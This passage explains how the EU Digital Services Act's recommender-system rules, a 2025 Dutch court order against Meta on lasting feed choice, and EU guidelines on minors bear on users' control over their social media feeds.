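
Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and any ways users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, users must be able to reach and change that setting easily. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling broadly means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour.

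Neither article mentions values. Article 27 helps Ruth see how the feed works, but it doesn't require a platform to add options it doesn't already offer. Article 38 lets her opt out of profiling, but it gives her no say over what replaces the profiled feed and no right to one that fits her values. The replacement might be a chronological feed or a list of whatever is popular, which would reflect the crowd's values. A feed ranked by Ruth's own weights might itself count as profiling, since it uses personal data about what she cares about.

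A Dutch case tested that right. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, complained that Meta made its unprofiled feeds hard to find and switched people back to the default when they reopened the app. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a lasting choice of feed that was easy to reach, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. The court reasoned that a choice that keeps disappearing defeats the Act's aim of giving people real control. The order was provisional and Meta said it would appeal, so a later ruling could interpret the Act differently.

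The order protects the decision to leave the profiled feed. It doesn't help someone who stays in that feed and rejects one interest, which is Trattner's case. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors come closest to a rule for that person. They recommend complete and permanent resets, and feedback that has swift, direct and lasting effects. If Ruth were 15 and said she wanted no more quarrels, a platform that followed the guidelines would have to make her request last. But the guidelines don't cover adults, and they are voluntary, although the Commission takes them into account when it judges whether a platform has met its legal duties to children.

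Trattner wants to extend the same principle to everyone through the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law that would cover unfair personalisation, among other things. The Commission was still preparing it in mid-November 2026. If the law included Trattner's three demands, adults could reject content and have that choice last. This would protect their values whenever they could express them as things to avoid, but X still wouldn't have to let them prioritise caring in their feeds.
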